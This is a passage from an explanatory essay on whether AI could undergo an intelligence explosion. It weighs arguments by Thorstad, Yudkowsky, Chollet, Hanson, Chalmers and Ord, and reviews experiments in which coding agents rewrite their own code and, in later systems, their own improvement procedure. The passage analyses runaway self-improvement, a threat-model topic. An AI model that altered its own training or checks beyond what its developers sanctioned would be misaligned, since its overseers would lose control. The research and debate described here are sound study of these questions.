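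Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks have some effect. In MIRI's reply, he guesses that if AI researchers' minds ran a thousand times faster, progress might become only 50 times faster. Making computers a thousand times faster for today's researchers would, he thinks, speed up progress by a factor of five at most. By the arithmetic of the ten-week cycle, the fifty-fold speed-up means that about 2% of the work stays at its old pace, while a limit of ten means that 10% does. The two sides agree about how bottlenecks work but disagree about how much of AI research can't be sped up. Neither Thorstad nor Yudkowsky measured that share, though later researchers have tried to estimate how much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research.

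Even with a permanent bottleneck, each system could still improve on the last. A laboratory that could never work more than ten times as fast as today could still produce a better model in every cycle. But singular growth requires cycles that keep getting shorter without limit, and the bottleneck would prevent that.

### Physical limits

Clever planning can't remove every obstacle. Thorstad's example is again Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years. Packing more transistors into the same area pushes more energy through it, which can overheat the circuit. Transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, which makes them hard to manufacture and subject to quantum effects that engineers could once ignore. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. When Thorstad wrote, many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in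 the 2020s, and most of the others thought it already had.

He concludes more generally that every route to better AI eventually runs into limits set by resources or the laws of physics. People may find a way around some of these limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look for one, and perhaps afterwards too.

Almost nobody disputes that there are limits. Yudkowsky accepts that even the smartest mind can't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of matter and usable energy. But he objects to treating a limit as a reason not to worry, since something can be limited and still dangerous, like the heat of a supernova. The limits on today's transistors don't show how far a series of AI designs could improve, because a new training method can produce a more capable model on the same chips. Human intelligence also seems unlikely to be close to the physical maximum, given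 that a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

Physical limits rule out endless growth, but Thorstad's point about delays is a stronger objection to a rapid explosion. If the next gain in a lineage depends on a new kind of chip, that gain may have to wait years while somebody develops and manufactures the chip, even if it is well within physical limits.

### Large inputs and modest gains

For the last of the five reasons, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows *sublinearly* with inputs such as processing speed and memory, meaning that doubling the inputs less than doubles the intelligence. He relies on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power people used grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly.

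Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. He thinks many readers will find that implausible, and that anyone who believes it has to explain what "intelligent" means here and show that this kind of intelligence brings a matching ability to design AI.

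The comparison with transistors is a good argument against treating hardware growth as growth in intelligence. The evidence from games is harder to interpret, because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. An 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points with every upgrade, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against the original version multiply by ten each time.

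Thorstad finds further support in *scaling laws*, the patterns by which a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, data or computing power. These are power laws, so each tenfold increase in an input reduces the error by the same percentage. If that percentage were 10, halving the error would take nearly four million times as much of the input. Here too, a small fall in error might make a small or a large difference to what the model can do.

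If Thorstad is right about sublinearity, an explosion driven by hardware alone would need faster-than-exponential hardware growth to keep intelligence growing exponentially. But Chalmers's argument is about better designers, and a better design can get more out of the same hardware. The objection is therefore strongest against lineages that improve by using more computing power. For lineages that improve through new designs, the more serious problem is that good ideas become harder to find.

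### Intelligence and its surroundings

Thorstad lets defenders assume that the concept of general intelligence makes sense, but Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, does not. In his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that the idea rests on a misunderstanding of both intelligence and self-improving systems.

In the passages MIRI quotes in its reply, Chollet describes a human mind as a product of its body, upbringing and culture. He asks whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop ordinary human abilities, and a gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have had no writing and only a small vocabulary to think with. People with exceptionally high IQs don't usually solve major unsolved problems or gain exceptional power. Chollet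 concludes that a superhuman brain in a human body in the modern world would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting it to produce more goods.

Chollet applies this to the design of AI. No individual human can build a superhuman AI, but civilisation might, through the work of billions of people and everything they have stored in books, tools and institutions. He thinks that the resulting AI, like a single human, could contribute to civilisation's next AI but couldn't develop a greater one by itself. He therefore denies even the first step of the induction for a lone machine. He accepts that civilisation as a whole has been improving itself recursively for a long time, and denies only that this improvement explodes.

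François Chollet argues that self-improvement is limited because no system exists in isolation. In an interview in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and a larger empire has a larger army with which to expand, yet neither has grown without limit. His main example is science, where he thinks progress has been roughly linear even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially. Physics, for instance, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before.

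The essay's argument from the "no free lunch" theorem is weaker. The theorem implies that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and Chollet infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some of the essay's criticisms valuable, but thought that using this theorem to show anything about the limits of AI was not a promising sign. Most of the problems the theorem covers have no pattern. In the real world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row will probably land heads again, and a mind that is good at finding patterns can do well in a great many situations.

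Yudkowsky's reply in MIRI's post is strongest against the evidence from gifted people. Human brains are all roughly similar in size, speed and design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that no primate ever could. Yudkowsky also distinguishes needing some experience from needing a lot. An AI might have to learn how to use an octopus's body, but that requirement matters little if the learning takes three days.

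He uses the game of Go as an example of a machine overtaking a whole culture. Human players had built up their knowledge over generations and recorded a vast number of games. AlphaGo Zero used none of those games, and after playing against itself for three days it surpassed every human player. This refutes the general claim that no single system can go further than human civilisation has gone. But AlphaGo Zero had a complete copy of its environment inside the computer, including the rules and a definite winner at the end of every game. An AI designer would have to train models and test them, which takes computing power and time. Chollet's point about surroundings therefore remains relevant to AI research, even though Go is a clear exception.

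Yudkowsky replies that the history of world economic output contradicts Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. He is right, but this only partly answers Chollet, because an economy growing by a few percent a year is nothing like an explosion. Yudkowsky largely agrees that science has made linear progress in recent decades, but he blames human institutions and the limits of human brains, which an AI might not share. If researchers are instead running out of easy discoveries, as Thorstad believes, AI systems that took over the research would face the same problem.

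### One lineage or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated the subject on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson disagreed. He argued that most economic progress comes from many small innovations, which different people make in different places and others buy, share or copy, and that single insights that change everything are rare. He also argued that a capable AI would need a vast amount of detailed knowledge, and that one project was unlikely to produce most of it alone.

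One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would make it better at building tools, which is close to the loop Yudkowsky had in mind. The team produced important inventions but never built a growing lead over the rest of the computer industry. Other organisations adopted its ideas and developed them further.

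Hanson thought that the world economy might make another jump like the ones that came with farming and industry, after which it could double in size within weeks or months. He expected machine minds to cause this, most likely in the form of computer simulations of human brains. He did not dispute that AI could improve AI or that growth could become explosive, only that all of this would happen inside one lineage.

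If the main question is whether progress could run away, the natural reply is to consider the feedback loop across the whole economy. Suppose one company designs a faster chip, a second finds a better way to train models on it, and a third uses both to train the most capable model yet. The first company then uses this model to design its next chip. None of the three improves itself unaided, but each advance helps produce the next. Progress would continue even if the third company's next model were worse than its last, as long as a competitor's was better.

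Whether a single project could leave everyone else behind is a separate question, and Yudkowsky has some evidence that it could. In the reply that MIRI published, he recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who discussed their moves on an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Like Solomonoff, Yudkowsky thinks human minds combine inefficiently because of the limits of speech. But chess players who have to agree on one move can't divide the work as an economy does, where people in thousands of specialised trades each solve a different problem.

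Hanson's argument would be weaker if one company's AI systems could do as much research as the rest of the world. Copies of these systems could specialise and share results with each other, much as people do through trade, so the company would have less to gain from outside ideas. It would still depend on the rest of the world for chips and electricity.

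## What counts as an improvement

An AI system can score higher than its predecessor on every published test and still be less useful for building the next system. Defenders and critics of the intelligence explosion don't always mean the same thing when they talk about AI getting better. Whether each system has to beat the one before it depends on which ability they mean, and sometimes on the scale used to measure that ability.

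### Scores, costs, speed and design

Suppose that system A builds system B, and their developer compares the two. The figures are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems solved, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Cost per problem | $2 | $1 |
| Time per problem | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Computer-hours needed to build a successor with half as many failures | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Suppose an AI system, A, trains a successor, B, that is more capable, cheaper and faster but needs three times as much computing to make the next improvement. This could happen if A trained B mainly on problems with a clear right answer. Designing a successor also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, and B's training may have done little to improve that judgement.

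B could also be faster without being cheaper, for example if it answered in half the time by using twice as many chips. A developer may care about other qualities too, and may withhold a more capable model because it fails safety tests.

The last row of the table has two possible explanations. B may be a worse designer than A, or it may have a harder job because A has already made the easy improvements. The developer could find out which by asking A to improve B. If A could halve B's failures in 2,000 hours, B is the worse designer. If A would need 6,000 hours, B is the better designer, and the next improvement is harder to find. Progress in a lineage could therefore slow down even if each design is a better designer than the one before it.

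The same improvement can sometimes show up as either a higher score or a lower cost. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares two versions of a model that cost the same per attempt, one of which succeeds 10% of the time and the other 40%. If a program can check the answers, the weaker version needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, while the stronger one needs five. The stronger version therefore lowers the cost for a developer who requires 90% reliability, but raises the score for one who allows only a single attempt.

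Sunehag compares systems by their *grasp* of a task, which is the performance they can reach with each amount of computing work. The systems being compared have to receive the same amount of extra information, because a hint would reduce the work a system has to do. For example, one chess program might play better when given a second per move, and another when given an hour. Neither has the better grasp overall, so which one counts as an improvement depends on the time allowed per move.

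### Replacing intelligence with two capacities

The original argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that intelligence is a single quantity measurable in any system. Many researchers believe in a general factor of human intelligence, called *g*, which correlates with many mental abilities. Others doubt that any single quantity should be called intelligence, or that abilities that correlate in humans would also correlate in machines.

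Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need this assumption. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is *self-amplifying*, meaning systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. H is something people care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability. If good programmers can create better programmers, programming ability could explode, and reasoning ability would rise with it.

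In his formal version, each capacity is a function that gives every system a positive number. G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x can give to a system it creates, so it does the same job as D(x) in the earlier examples. He then defines two relations:

- G *strictly tracks* H if a rise in G always brings at least a proportionate rise in H. In symbols, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
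- G *loosely tracks* H if a high enough G guarantees any level of H. For every level y there is a level x such that all systems with G above x have H above y.

G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if humans can create a system with more G than they have and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems that follow. The argument has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems that follow.

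So if there are no defeaters, there will be systems with far more of both G and H than humans have. Strict tracking has the same role here as the proportionality thesis, so the same induction as before shows that G eventually passes every level. Loose tracking then ensures that H does too.

The two capacities don't have to rise at the same rate. Chalmers considers a case in which H rises 100-fold only when G rises 1,000-fold. If G doubles each generation, H takes ten generations to rise 100-fold, compared with seven for G.

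### When the two capacities come apart

G could explode without much effect on anything people care about. Chalmers gives the example of a system that improves greatly at programming but not at solving scientific or social problems. He finds an explosion in the capacity to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy, and suggests that intelligence may correlate more strongly with calculation than with wisdom.

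H may also have a ceiling. A better programmer could write a better weather forecasting program, but only until the program extracted everything useful from the available measurements. After that, no further gain in programming ability, however large, would improve the forecast. Loose tracking would then fail, even though the two capacities had risen together at first.

Ord gives a reason to expect such failures in current AI. Much recent progress comes from a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works when a program can check whether an answer is right. On tasks without such a check, performance may stop improving. He thinks current designs might fail at those tasks even with unlimited computing power.

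Chalmers replies to worries of this kind that the relation between G and H only has to hold in one type of system, as with the proportionality thesis. He adds that G doesn't have to track H itself, as long as it tracks the ability to *create* systems with H. A brilliant designer might not be happy, but it might be able to build happy systems as offshoots of the main lineage if it chose to.

The second reply works best when the designer can recognise what it is trying to create. An AI system that couldn't tell good philosophy from bad would have trouble building a good philosopher, however well it could program. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities are correlated to make any explosion an interesting one, but he regards the strength of the correlations as an open question. The argument still requires evidence that other capacities increase along with the one that amplifies itself, though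 it no longer requires a single quantity called intelligence.

### The same progress on different scales

People can agree that one system is better than another but disagree about how much better. With the Elo ratings described earlier, for example, steady gains in points multiply a program's odds of winning. Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength. A player ten times as strong as another has ten-to-one odds of winning. Papers that describe progress in computer chess as linear could equally call it exponential, and he thinks it is unclear which description is better.

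Chalmers's argument has the same difficulty. If a lineage starts with humans at 2 and each system scores twice as high as its maker, the scores are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the gains are proportionate, as his thesis requires. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same scores become 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first AI still scores twice as high as humans, so it should be able to create something at least twice as good as the best humans could create. Their best was the first AI itself, at 2, so it should be able to reach 4, but it only reaches 3. The proportionality thesis is false on the new scale, although the systems are the same.

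The threshold for superintelligence also depends on the scale. If superintelligence means 100 times the human score, the lineage reaches it in seven generations on the original scale and 99 on the logarithmic scale.

Chalmers accepts that his argument fails on some scales. He restricts it to scales that match the ordinary idea of intelligence closely enough for the conclusion to be interesting. This rules out some strange scales, but the ordinary idea is vague about amounts. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than the average physicist, but few could say whether the difference was 10% or tenfold. Critics face the same problem, because gains that shrink on one scale may be steady or growing on another.

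### What survives a change of scale

According to Ord, the choice of scale matters much less for one important threshold, which is whether growth is singular. Growth is singular if the measure passes every finite level before a certain date. Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A score and its logarithm are similar, so if one has singular growth, the other does too.

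For example, suppose a system's score is always 1 divided by the number of years left until some date. The table uses base-10 logarithms.

| Time left | Score | Logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| A tenth of a year | 10 | 1 |
| A thousandth of a year (about 9 hours) | 1,000 | 3 |
| A millionth of a year (about 30 seconds) | 1,000,000 | 6 |

The logarithm rises much more slowly, but it still passes every level before the same date.

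Growth that is merely faster than exponential may not remain so when the measure is replaced by its logarithm. Ord considers a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm rises only with the square of time, which is slower than exponential. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the choice of scale, but whether it is singular often doesn't.

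Whether growth is singular is the question that depends least on scale, but answering it is of limited practical use because real AI systems could at most approximate singular growth for a while. Such growth also requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

The same improvement can be infinite on one measure and finite on another. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system with a 10% chance of failing in any hour runs for about 10 hours between failures. If the chance falls to 1%, it runs for about 100 hours, and at 0.1% for about 1,000. If it never failed, the time between failures would be infinite. As Ord points out, this would only mean that reliability had reached 100%, which is not paradoxical. He compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an infinity in an early mathematical description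 turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

A widely used measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would only mean that the model was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test. The model might still be worse than a human at learning from a few examples or at creative work, and other systems might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

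An unsuitable scale can make a lineage with a ceiling look like an explosion. In the earlier example of a lineage that never passes 120, the scores were 100, 110, 115 and 117.5, which are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points short of the ceiling. Dividing 20 by each of these distances gives new scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8. On this scale, each system can build one twice as good as itself, so the proportionality thesis holds exactly and the score grows without limit. Proportionate gains are therefore evidence of an explosion only if there is an independent reason to care about the scale.

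### Recursive gain

Another approach is to measure how much work the next improvement takes. Sunehag does this with the idea of *recursive gain*, which compares a successor with the system that helped produce it. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Check that the producer really helped. Changing some part of it should change how the successor comes about.
2. Choose a rule for judging how much a new system improves on the system that actually produced it.
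3. Allow the producer and the successor the same amount of extra information, and count their work in the same way.
4. Find the least work that each needs to make a comparable improvement to itself.

Recursive gain is positive if the successor needs less work than its producer did. It is also positive if, with the same work and information, the successor can make a larger improvement than its producer could. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a chain of systems.

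The second step keeps us from mistaking a head start for skill at making improvements. If the target were a fixed score of 90, a system at 80 would probably reach it with less work than a system at 60 because it started closer, even if it were no better at making improvements.

System B has no recursive gain by this test because it needs 3,000 hours where A needed 1,000. This is true even if B is the better designer and needs more time only because its job is harder. The definition is therefore stricter than requiring each system to be better at design than the last.

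The problem of scale partly remains, because someone still has to decide which improvements are comparable. Suppose B needed only 900 hours to halve its failures, going from 80 problems solved to 90. A needed 1,000 hours to halve its own, so B has a recursive gain if the standard is halving failures. If the standard is solving 20 more problems, B would have to solve them all, which might take far more than 1,000 hours or be impossible.

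The computation needed for an improvement of a fixed size can't keep falling forever, because computing work comes in whole steps and every improvement takes at least one. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps and each later one takes at least one step fewer than the one before, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times. Larger savings reach the limit much sooner. Work that starts at a trillion steps can halve only about 40 times before it reaches a single step. For recursive gains to continue beyond this point, the improvements have to get larger or the systems have to receive more information.

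Sunehag illustrates the definition with a small search program. A catalogue lists all 16 four-digit strings of 0s and 1s in no particular order, and the program has to find 0000. It divides the catalogue by first digit, then divides the strings beginning with 0 by second digit, and so on. It keeps every group it makes. When it later has to find 1000, the strings beginning with 1 are already together, so it has less to do. The searches for 1100 and 1110 benefit in the same way.

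Each round makes two more strings quick to find, so by that measure the size of the improvement stays the same. The four rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. Undoing the first division from one round makes the next round take as many instructions as that round did, which confirms that the saving comes from earlier work. The program meets the definition of recursive self-improvement without leading to runaway progress, since its savings shrink from 137 instructions to 73 and then 41, and it finishes after four rounds.

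### Human work and machine work

The result of such a comparison can also depend on whose work counts. Sunehag recommends separate totals for people and machines, because AI agents may reduce the hours researchers spend on each improvement while increasing the total computation.

Suppose a laboratory's researchers can do 400 hours of work a week and its computers can do 1,000 units of computation. If people and machines work fully in parallel, the slower of the two determines how long each improvement takes.

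| Improvement | Human work | Machine work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 hours | 2,000 units | 10 weeks |
| Second | 2,000 hours | 4,000 units | 5 weeks |
| Third | 1,000 hours | 8,000 units | 8 weeks |

The second improvement takes half as long as the first, even though the machines do twice as much work. By the third, the laboratory has too few computers, and progress slows unless it buys more. Gains look steady throughout if we count only researchers' hours, even though each improvement takes more computation than the one before.

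Progress can therefore speed up for a time without AI models getting better at improving themselves. Sunehag adds that it can also speed up when more people contribute or share their results more widely. A shorter gap between AI models is thus not enough to show recursive self-improvement.

### Testing a successor against its parent

To tell whether a system has become better at making improvements, researchers need to rule out other causes, such as extra computing power or human help. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for this in robotics. It distinguishes the *learner*, which acquires skills, from the *learning procedure*, which determines what the learner practises and how it learns from the results. An *improver* revises the learning procedure.

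Consider a robot arm that keeps dropping things because its training reward counts a slipping grasp as a success. More practice might improve its grip a little. Correcting the reward might help any robot trained with it to learn faster. Neither result shows that the improver has become better at correcting rewards. For that, Luo and colleagues require two further tests:

- **R1:** The improver keeps what it learned from earlier repairs. When it meets new failures, its learning procedures must teach robots better than those it would have produced without that knowledge. The robots in the comparison start from the same point and have the same resources.
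- **R2:** The improver uses its knowledge to help revise itself. The new version must be a better improver than its parent. It must also beat a control version, which comes from revising the same parent with the same new repair records but without the acquired knowledge.

Suppose that robots trained by the parent succeed 70% of the time. Here are three possible results for R2:

| Revision using the acquired knowledge | Revision without it | Result |
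|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | Passes |
| 80% | 80% | Fails, because the knowledge made no difference |
| 68% | 60% | Fails, because the new version is worse than its parent |

Requiring a successor to beat its parent prevents a system from passing the test by copying itself. The test shows whether a single gain was recursive. Progress can continue even if some revisions fail it, because a laboratory can discard them.

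R2 also treats system B differently from Sunehag's definition. It compares two revisions of the same parent, which separates the effect of the acquired knowledge from the difficulty of the job. A better designer facing harder problems could therefore pass R2 and still have no recursive gain. R2 is more useful for finding out whether a system has learned to improve itself, while recursive gain is more useful for finding out whether improvements are taking fewer resources, which matters more for a runaway process.

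Luo and colleagues found no controlled robot study that passes either test. One of the closest results comes from HARBOR, a system that designs rewards for training robots and keeps notes on what worked. With its accumulated experience, it redesigned the reward for a simulated block-stacking task in 30 minutes instead of four hours. But the task was the same both times, and nobody ran a control with the notes frozen. On real robots, such controls take time and wear out parts because every repair requires physical trials.

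Software is easier to test, and the evidence there is stronger. HyperAgents is a system in which the agent that makes the changes can also change itself. Luo and colleagues report using it to design rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score was 0.372 when the agent making the changes could improve itself, and 0.213 when researchers kept that agent fixed for the same number of rounds. Each figure comes from five runs. On a different task, grading answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems, the improved agents achieved an improvement of 0.630, while the original agent achieved none.

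This is good evidence that a system can become better at making improvements, at least over a limited number of rounds. It doesn't show which of the things the agents had learned made the difference, because the control held the whole agent fixed instead of withholding particular knowledge.

In the AIDE² experiment, a fixed agent rewrote the code of a research agent, and the changes it accepted also helped on four sets of tasks that had not been used to choose them. Researchers then put the improved research agent in charge of the rewriting. Luo and colleagues report that it reached a final score of 0.780 over three runs, compared with 0.782 for the version designed by humans. The developers called the comparison inconclusive. The agent had become better at its research tasks, but there was no sign that it had become better at improving agents. This fits a finding from a related system, the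 Huxley-Gödel Machine, that an agent's own test score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

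## Whether refining the last design is the natural route

A designer who wants a better AI system can change the best one available while keeping most of its design (*refinement*) or start again on a different plan (*fresh design*). People who imagine a program editing its own code usually have refinement in mind. If refinement were the only practical route, a lineage could improve only as far as a series of small changes allowed.

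The two routes overlap. The transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, was a new design in 2017, but it built on years of work on earlier kinds of network, as *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Methods that people can extend

The main reason to refine a working design is that most of it is already right. Suppose an AI agent has 20 parts, all of which have to work, and each newly built part has a 90% chance of working. A developer who replaces one part has a 90% chance of getting a working agent, compared with about 12% for rebuilding all 20. Small changes are also easier to learn from. If the test score falls after one change, the cause is obvious, but after 20 changes any of them could be responsible.

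The history of machine learning gives some support to refinement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, report in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing power needed to match a leading 2012 image-recognition system has since fallen by about a factor of three each year. They attribute such efficiency gains largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

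Chalmers relies on a similar idea for his extension premise, the step from human-level AI to AI+. He defines an *extendible method* as a way of making AI that people can easily improve, so that it yields more intelligent systems. If people create AI by such a method, it follows from the definition that they can go on to create AI+. The argument therefore depends on which methods are extendible, and Chalmers expects three to qualify:

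- **Direct programming.** People can improve almost every program that anyone has written.
- **Machine learning.** People can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process.
- **Artificial evolution.** People can improve the way they vary and select programs, or run the process for longer.

His first exception is biological reproduction, which routinely produces human-level intelligence. Parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing, though genetic engineering might change that.

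The other exception is brain emulation, which simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Better emulation makes the copy more accurate, but even a perfect copy of an average brain would be only as intelligent as that brain. Copying an AI model likewise adds workers without making them more intelligent.

Emulation could still lead to AI+ indirectly. Emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and people could modify the emulations or study them to learn how thinking works. Chalmers also considers enhancing living brains, but suspects this would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Biological tissue limits a brain's speed, and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think. He expects that people or their successors would eventually drop the biological core or design wholly new systems. In both cases, the series of systems continues only by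 switching to a different design.

The extension premise requires only one improvement, though, and a method that is easy to improve once may have little room for improvement after ten rounds.

### Local peaks

Refinement can get stuck even when much better designs exist. This happens at a *local peak*, a design that beats every design close to it but isn't the best overall. Local peaks arise because the parts of a system depend on one another, so a change that improves one design can harm another.

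Suppose a developer wants to improve a coding agent that edits files by rewriting them in full. A new tool can replace single lines, but the agent's instructions were written for the old one. The table gives invented test scores for each combination of tool and instructions.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old editing tool | 60 | 50 |
| New editing tool | 52 | 80 |

A developer who always keeps the best design tries the new tool, sees the score fall from 60 to 52 and discards the tool. The new instructions score only 50 with the old tool, so the developer discards them too, and the search ends at 60. Another developer keeps the agent that scored 52 and adds the new instructions, which raises its score to 80.

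The first developer could also have made both changes at once, but only by knowing which two belonged together. An agent with 20 replaceable parts has 20 possible single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so a blind search through larger changes soon takes a great many trials. A designer who understands why the new tool failed can go straight to changing the instructions. So whether a search gets stuck depends on the designer as well as the design, and better designers should get stuck less often.

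Local peaks may also be rarer among complicated designs, which can be changed in more ways. If each possible change had an independent 10% chance of helping, a simple design with ten possible changes would be at a local peak about 35% of the time. A complicated design with 100 possible changes would be at one only about once in 38,000 cases. But changes are less likely to help as a design gets better. If the chance fell to 1%, the complicated design would be at a local peak about 37% of the time.

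Chalmers considers the objection that human intelligence is a local peak, with no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones. He doesn't find this very plausible, though he doesn't rule it out. The objection would matter most for AI that closely resembled a human brain. An AI with a different design might already be on the slope of a higher peak.

### An archive of self-modifying agents

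Zhang and colleagues tested whether keeping worse designs helps. Their Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name partly from the machine in Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent, a language model connected to simple tools for running commands and editing files, and repeats four steps:

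1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent examine its own test results, propose a new feature and add it to its own code.
3. Test the resulting agent on a few programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

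The researchers used two benchmarks: SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot, in which they write solutions in several programming languages. One run produced 80 new agents and took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The best agents had more precise editing tools, made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best attempt.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers compared it with three restricted versions.

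| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

(The Polyglot scores come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%.)

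Without an archive of earlier agents, the system made almost no progress, because after a bad change, a worse agent had to make the next one. Letting the system return to its best agent, and so recover from bad changes, raised the SWE-bench score by about 17 points. Letting it sometimes build on lower-scoring agents too added another ten.

The agent that did best on SWE-bench had two ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. Rejecting every decline would have ended that lineage at round 4. Some declines may have been measurement errors, since the researchers tested many agents on 60 tasks or fewer. An archive helps in that case too, because agents that scored too low by chance can still be developed further, and the search doesn't rely entirely on one that scored too high. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of escaping local peaks.

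Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Its eight-point lead over always changing the best agent is therefore probably not luck, though that method can get stuck early, so its scores may vary more from run to run.

The comparison with an unchanging designer is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. When the original agent made every change, progress came early and then slowed. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced for SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The modified agents appear to have been better designers, or at least less likely to break what they were changing.

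### When a good score is a poor guide

The search still needs a way to choose which agents to build on. In an earlier system called SICA, the agent with the best test results made the next change, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes selects other agents but still favours those with high scores. Both methods are based on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming problems will have better descendants.

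Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is an unreliable guide to how good its descendants will be. They measured how closely each system's ranking of agents matched how good the agents' descendants became. Rankings based on agents' own scores had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

Their system instead judges an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tasks that the whole clade has solved and divides by the number attempted. Suppose two agents and their offspring each attempt 100 tasks:

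| | Own score | Scores of three offspring | Score of the whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 40, 45, 42 | 44.25% |
| Agent B | 40 | 52, 55, 57 | 51% |

A search that chooses agents by their own scores would build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. It chooses partly at random, so that agents with little evidence behind them still get tried. The machine's measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the quality of later descendants on the two benchmarks. Some of its advantage over an agent's own score is to be expected, because it uses information about descendants that already exist. For an agent with no offspring, the measure is just the agent's own score.

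The improved choices seemed to help. The new system's best agent solved 56.67% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% and 53.33% for the best agents from the two older systems. The new system also needed less than half the processor time. The comparison with SICA is incomplete because SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

These results support one of Chalmers's own worries about the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems need not be better designers. However, all the agents in such a search share the same language model, so they probably differ much less in ability than successive generations of models do. A score that predicts little among similar agents might predict a good deal across a wider range of ability. Similarly, height is a poor guide to success among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall, but a much better guide in the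 general population.

### What later systems left fixed

Researchers have since let agents change more of the improvement process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents edited their own code, but people had written the procedure for deciding what to improve. In the HyperAgents system that designed robot rewards, agents can edit that procedure too (*Hyperagents*, 2026). Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a software problem instead of between rounds of testing, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

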